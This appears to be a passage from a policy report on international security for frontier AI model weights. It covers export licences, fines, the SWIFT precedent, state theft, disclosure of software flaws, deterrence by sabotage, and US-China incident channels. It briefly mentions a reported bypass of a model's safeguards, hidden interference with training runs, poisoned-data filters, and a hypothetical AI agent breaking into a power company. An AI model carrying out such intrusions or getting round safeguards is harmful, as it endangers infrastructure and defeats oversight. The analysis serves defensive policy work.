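### Export licences

A government that controls chip exports can require good security before it approves a sale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions are easiest to enforce before delivery, because chips are hard to take back. Sending the chips in batches, with an inspection before each one, gives the buyer a reason to keep complying for as long as it wants more. It also limits how many chips the buyer could pass on to smugglers.

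Licences for models have a shorter and more erratic history. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that required a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it largely exempted companies from the United States and 18 close partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The rule's value lay in the security conditions it set for foreign data centres that received weights legally, since requiring licences would have done little to stop thieves directly.

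In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further with a single company, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update links the order to a report that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

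The order showed that a government can stop a developer under its control within days, but it was badly aimed. Anyone who had already stolen the weights could have kept using them, while defenders in allied countries lost a tool. The affected governments had no obvious way to examine the evidence or appeal. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. If many states do so, the next order will hurt them less but also put less pressure on anyone.

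An agency could make this kind of suspension more precise. It could ask the developer's government to stop use of a model at one insecure site, or to limit use to named defenders, while the developer made repairs. Developers would need to verify their customers beforehand, since Anthropic's shutdown became total mainly because the company hadn't verified its customers.

### Fines and shared networks

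The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That is a large penalty for neglecting SL3, but it is small compared with the cost of SL5, which Nevo puts at tens of billions of dollars for facilities across the United States. The Commission's power to order a model's recall is therefore the stronger threat, as long as the company wants European customers.

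Heavy fines also give companies a reason to hide breaches. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company that conceals a theft has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the fine is the same either way, the company can expect to pay only a fifth as much by saying nothing. For reporting to cost less, the fine for concealment has to be more than five times the fine after a prompt report. If the maximum fine is €600 million, a company that reports promptly should pay less than €120 million. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report in time.

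Banks have an enforcement system that depends less on fines. In February 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's access to SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment orders, to request $951 million from its account in New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked most of the orders, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and the thieves kept most of it. They had broken into a badly protected SWIFT customer, and SWIFT's central systems had not failed.

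SWIFT responded with 16 mandatory security controls for every institution on its network. Each institution had to declare by the end of 2017 whether it complied, and nearly nine in ten met the deadline. Banks can ask to see one another's declarations, so a bank with weak security may lose business, and SWIFT can report that bank to its national supervisor. Banks assessed themselves at first, but since 2021 they have needed an independent assessment, though their own internal auditors may carry it out.

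Cloud companies and chip makers could set similar conditions for AI developers. A cloud company could refuse to host a frontier model without a current certificate, and developers could ask to see the certificates of every supplier that handles their weights. This could start without a treaty. But SWIFT is a single network serving thousands of banks, whereas a few cloud companies compete for even fewer frontier developers, and none of them will want to turn away a customer worth billions. The largest cloud companies also develop models themselves, so they would be setting rules for their rivals. Governments would probably have to impose the same condition on all cloud companies.

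### When the thief is a state

US prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over the Bangladesh theft, but he has never stood trial. SWIFT's programme made other banks harder to rob and did nothing to punish the government he allegedly worked for. Most of the measures above have the same limitation, because certificates, fines and recalls put pressure on the developer that lost the weights but cannot be used against the state that took them.

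Criminal charges alone rarely help. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, and none of them has appeared in an American court. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. But Syria was weak and had few allies, and it still denied the attacks.

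Refusing to sell chips works against a state that needs to import them. The United States has less left to withhold from China than from the Emirates, because it already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China also makes AI chips of its own. Other countries would find it hard to withhold chips from the United States if it committed the theft, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan manufactures the best of them and the Netherlands supplies machines the factories need, but both depend on the United States for their defence.

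A state that belongs to the agency receives warnings, has its certificates recognised by other members, and can send inspectors to its rivals' sites. The founders could agree that a victim may suspend these benefits for a suspected thief for 90 days, once the agency's investigators have confirmed that a theft took place. The victim would not have to reveal its intelligence, and a mistaken accusation would do limited damage. But suspending inspections would leave the victim knowing less about what its rival was doing with the stolen model. It would be wiser to suspend certificates and new chip deliveries first and keep the inspectors in place.

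## Getting rival states to take part

Threatening to suspend benefits works only against states that have joined the agency, and the United States and China, whose membership matters most, have reasons to stay out. Both know a great deal about protecting secrets because their intelligence services are so good at stealing them. Each would like to secure its own AI models while still being able to steal its rival's.

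### Agencies that both defend and attack

The same organisation often defends its own country's networks and spies on other countries. The NSA protects sensitive US government networks and collects foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In China, the Ministry of State Security spies abroad and controls the centre that runs a national database of software flaws. In 2014 the New York Times, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, which now designs AI chips. If the US and China sent experts to an international agency, some of those experts would have colleagues at home trying to break into the other side's companies.

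An agreement could still benefit both governments. Suppose each would most like its own projects to be secure while its rival's are exposed, and would least like the reverse. If each also prefers both sides being secure to both being exposed, both gain from a common standard, though each will be tempted to keep a secret way into the other's projects. But a government that fears what its rival is building more than it fears theft may prefer that both sides stay exposed.

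### How a government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The conflict is sharpest over software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. A government that finds one can either tell the maker, who will then fix it for friends and enemies alike, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

In November 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which governs this choice. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and proposes to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies, including the departments of commerce and homeland security, have five working days to object. If they disagree, a board of their representatives tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. The board weighs the intelligence the flaw could yield against how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are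 to find the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The process has gaps. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can prevent disclosure. An official summary for 2023 reports 39 disclosed flaws but not how many the government kept secret.

The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. After someone stole the tool that exploited it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, a worm used the stolen tool to attack computers without the fix. It disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computers worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

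Under China's rules, the government learns of flaws even earlier. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to report a newly found flaw in their products to the industry ministry. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concluded in 2023 that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which could exploit a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

Keeping a software flaw secret is worth less if somebody else is likely to find it soon. In 2017, RAND estimated that outsiders find and publish about 6 per cent of secret flaws each year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The chance of rediscovery over three years is 17 per cent at a yearly rate of 6 per cent, and 49 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent. Both estimates are probably too low now that defenders using Anthropic's Mythos Preview have found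 more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If the yearly rate were 50 per cent, the chance over three years would be 88 per cent.

If an international agency could warn manufacturers about security flaws, governments would lose some control over whether those flaws are disclosed. Suppose inspectors found a flaw in the firmware of a common AI chip and told the manufacturer. Every developer could install the fix, and any intelligence service that had used the flaw to watch a rival's data centre would lose its access. A service that had spent years gaining that access would object to rules that let inspectors report the flaw.

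Members would therefore rarely give the agency a flaw they still wanted to use. The agency would have to rely on flaws that companies, independent researchers and its own inspectors found, and no member should be able to block a report to the manufacturer. States could also promise not to keep secret any flaws they find in a few components that everyone's security depends on, such as the device that caps outbound data. Nobody could verify that promise, but a theft or leak could expose a government that broke it, just as one exposed flaws the NSA had kept secret.

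### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rivals should remain able to damage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes the fullest case for this view. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now chief AI officer at Meta.

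Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might gain power over all others or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would rather wreck the project than let it finish. They could start with spying, move on to hidden interference with training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Because every state can foresee this, none should dare to rush for superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation between the leading states.

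Critics doubt that a rival would recognise a rush in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that AI progress is much harder to observe than missiles, partly because a better algorithm can replace many chips. David Abecassis of MIRI pointed out that the original proposal set no clear line that a state must not cross. If AI systems were already improving themselves quickly when the rival noticed, sabotage might come too late.

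Others doubt that the threat would work even if the rival noticed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that sabotage would usually delay a project, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys a country. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether a state could reliably disable a rival's AI programme and whether it would risk a war to try. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed. They proposed fully automated AI research as the line no state should cross.

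The odds of successful sabotage matter a great deal. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a rush in time, and its sabotage then has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. The project would have a 30 per cent chance of failing. A government that expected a decisive victory might accept that risk, although the prospect of war would make it more cautious. If strong security reduced both of the rival's chances to 20 per cent, the project's chance of failing would drop to 4 per cent.

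The drone strikes of 2026 showed that an attacker can close a data centre for months. Ukraine also hit sites in Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries were already at war, and Yandex says its supercomputers survived, so the strikes are weak evidence of how a state would respond to a first attack in peacetime.

If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, putting every frontier project at SL5 would weaken the deterrent against rushing ahead, but not remove it, because isolating a network doesn't protect it from missiles. It would block the quieter kinds of sabotage and leave a frightened rival with the kinds most likely to start a war. If they are wrong, leaving projects exposed invites theft and sabotage without restraining anyone.

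Moving from weak to strong security is risky. A state that learns its rival will seal its sites in six months may steal from them or sabotage them while it still can.

Inspections could ease the problem. A rival wants a way into a project partly to find out what it is doing and partly to be able to stop it. Inspectors could meet the first need by confirming that a site is not carrying out a forbidden training run. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend inspections, with AI tools that would report violations without exposing unrelated secrets. States that take deterrence seriously should therefore object much less to SL5 if it comes with inspections.

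### Whether secure developers race less

A developer whose lead is safe from theft has room to slow down, but a rival that can't see this may speed up. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each team's score is its ability minus the effort it puts into safety. The highest score wins, and a winner that put little effort into safety is more likely to cause a disaster. Suppose the leader's ability is ten points above that of a rival that puts no effort into safety. The leader can put almost ten points of effort into safety and still win, but only about two if theft cuts its lead to two points.

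In the same model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This suggests that secrecy helps, but the teams in the model know the range of abilities their rivals could have and do not exaggerate the threat.

Governments have exaggerated their rivals' progress before. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared Germany would build one first. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, and by then the American project had its own momentum. In the late 1950s, many US officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful, yet the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone.

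The current US government wants to extend its lead in AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI and argued that their substantial lead is the best protection against attacks. On this view, better security would give the companies no reason to slow down.

A lead in AI may still make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

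The historical cases suggest that developers should keep model weights secret but let rivals see the scale of the work. If inspectors counted a developer's chips and confirmed how much computing power its largest training run used, a rival would have less reason to suspect that the developer was secretly racing ahead. The rival would still know little about the developer's new algorithms, so some fear would remain.

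### American help for Soviet nuclear sites

Rivals have helped each other with security before. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had argued that loose weapons endangered Americans more than well-guarded ones did. Under this programme and its successors, the US paid for fences, cameras and radiation detectors, and helped Russian sites account for their nuclear material. From 1994, scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly.

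Secrecy was a constant difficulty. Russia kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive buildings, so the two sides sometimes had to accept photographs as evidence that the equipment was in place. The cooperation lasted more than 20 years. In late 2014, months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help at most of its sites.

US help in securing Russian nuclear material in the 1990s is an encouraging precedent, but it only partly fits AI. Russia could barely pay its guards then, while China can pay for its own security. The United States also had no use for stolen Russian plutonium, but its intelligence services would value seeing inside a Chinese AI project. The two governments are therefore more likely to exchange methods than equipment or advisers.

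The debate over warhead locks more closely resembles the problem with AI. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, apparently hoping the Soviet Union would adopt it too.

Sharing the technology itself was more controversial. According to a 2007 New York Times report, the United States had spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had not supplied the locks. American officials feared that supplying them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the design of a lock can reveal how a warhead works. Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos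 weapons laboratory, thought the secrecy made no sense and wanted to help every nuclear state prevent unauthorised use.

A lock on nuclear weapons can also make them easier to deploy, since a government that trusts the lock worries less about a rogue officer. Similarly, a government with a very secure enclave might build a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that China would share Pakistan's fear of foreign hardware.

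### What rivals could share

Cryptographers have a rule, published by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A government can share any method that passes this test without much risk of helping an attacker.

| Method | Share it with a rival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Yes | Knowing the rule does not give a thief an accomplice |
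| Hardware that caps outbound data | Yes, including the design | The physical limit holds even if the thief knows it |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Yes, but not the choice of segments | A saboteur who knew the choice would avoid them |
| Tamper-resistant casings | General principles only | Exact details let an attacker practise on a copy |
| Filters for poisoned data | General principles only | An attacker could adjust examples until they passed |
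| Alarm settings | No | A thief could stay just below them |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Procedures and overall results | The tasks could help to train a model for attacks |

Sharing even the safe methods has a drawback, because a rival with better defences is harder to spy on and could use those defences to hide a forbidden project. Governments may therefore want to exchange inspection rights along with the stronger methods.

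Rival states may find it easiest to start by cooperating on testing. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods would show both sides which models need the strongest protection, but not how to protect them.

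### Washington's voluntary approach

The US government leaves most AI security to the companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

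In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures. It is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters. The government and the companies have since agreed on deadlines. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls and a meeting of an independent board committee are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could learn a lot about a company's weaknesses, but these arrangements give foreign governments no way to check the findings.

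Trump says he rejects global rules because they would destroy the technology's potential, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But on 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

Even close allies can't count on access to American models. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the administration wanted to be sure the models were secure before partners received them. This makes some sense, because each recipient could leak them. But testers who only send questions to a model don't need its weights, so the risk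 from them is smaller.

The block stopped British officials from reviewing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington reversed it in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

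### Beijing's objections

China's government suspects that the United States proposes limits on AI to hold China back. When US and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the Los Angeles Times that China tends to see any American proposal for restrictions as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Later in 2024, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

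US policy gives China grounds for suspicion. In mid-November 2026, days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. The US government defends the limits by arguing that Chinese models are already used in cyberattacks and that the American lead is the best defence.

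China wants the UN to have the central role. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. On 16 November, a reporter asked another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said states should not divide along ideological lines or form exclusive small circles, according to Yicai.

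China is also building its own organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. That focus may appeal to governments that want chips and training more than safety rules, and the organisation would give China more influence than it could have in a US-led club. None of these positions commits China to admitting foreign inspectors.

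### The incident channel between the United States and China

Alarm over Mythos Preview helped bring the US and Chinese governments back to talks in May 2026. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks in New York, according to China's commerce ministry. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

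The channel is mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the two sides have not publicly said what counts as an incident or who will answer at each end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model would count.

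Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. They might then not notify each other of a quiet theft of model weights, although it could be more dangerous.

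A government whose model weights had been stolen would also hesitate to tell the state most likely to have taken them. Doing so would confirm that the theft had worked and might reveal how the government found out. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents than to espionage. If sabotage were suspected, however, even a denial could be useful if it gave engineers time to look for an ordinary fault.

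Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* reports that Trump told NBC both leaders considered at least some limits a good thing but had not discussed definitions. Xi's published wording was similarly general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

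The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next formal dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December no result had been made public, so it is unclear whether it took place. McGuire thinks September's modest outcome may already be close to the most that current relations allow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls would be an easy way to start and would not reveal either side's defences.

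### Countries without frontier developers

The 22 signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call include Australia's prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States or China. The signatories can agree on standards among themselves but can't open a data centre in California or Beijing to inspectors.

The EU's position is mixed. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Britain wants to act as an honest broker and to make common principles for frontier AI the main subject of its G20 presidency. It has the best-funded public testing institute, but the September block showed how much the institute depends on Washington.

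Singapore has proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named distrust between countries as the main obstacle and suggested starting with comparable tests and reports of cross-border incidents. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed the plan by 23 November. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that.

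They also report that, in the consultations before the first dialogue, governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An agency that offered training and help with securing hospitals or power grids would probably attract more governments than one that offered only inspections of foreign companies.

States that rely on other countries' models have good reasons to want an agency, but pressing for strict rules could annoy the government that controls their access. Chatham House says such middle powers can either align with the United States or China, which may bring investment but doesn't guarantee access in a crisis, or coordinate with one another. It suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for private contacts if the US-Chinese talks stall.

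Building a national model is rarely a realistic alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a country that can just afford to build a leading model today would need eight times as much money to build one in three years.

Some of these countries have influence through the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. According to the Egyptian site El Balad, the Dutch foreign minister said in November that export controls were a Dutch decision and opposed a US bill to tighten them. Pax Silica plans to test a system in Panama's ports that records where chip shipments come from. This system could later supply data for a chip register.

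Countries that host foreign data centres could do even more. The Gulf states want chips and customers, and after the Iranian strikes they know that a data centre can become a target. Accepting inspections might help them obtain chips, although China may see the inspectors as serving Washington. Without waiting for the United States or China to join an agency, a host could make a current security certificate a condition of a building permit or a grid connection. American and Chinese companies would then have to meet the standard there.
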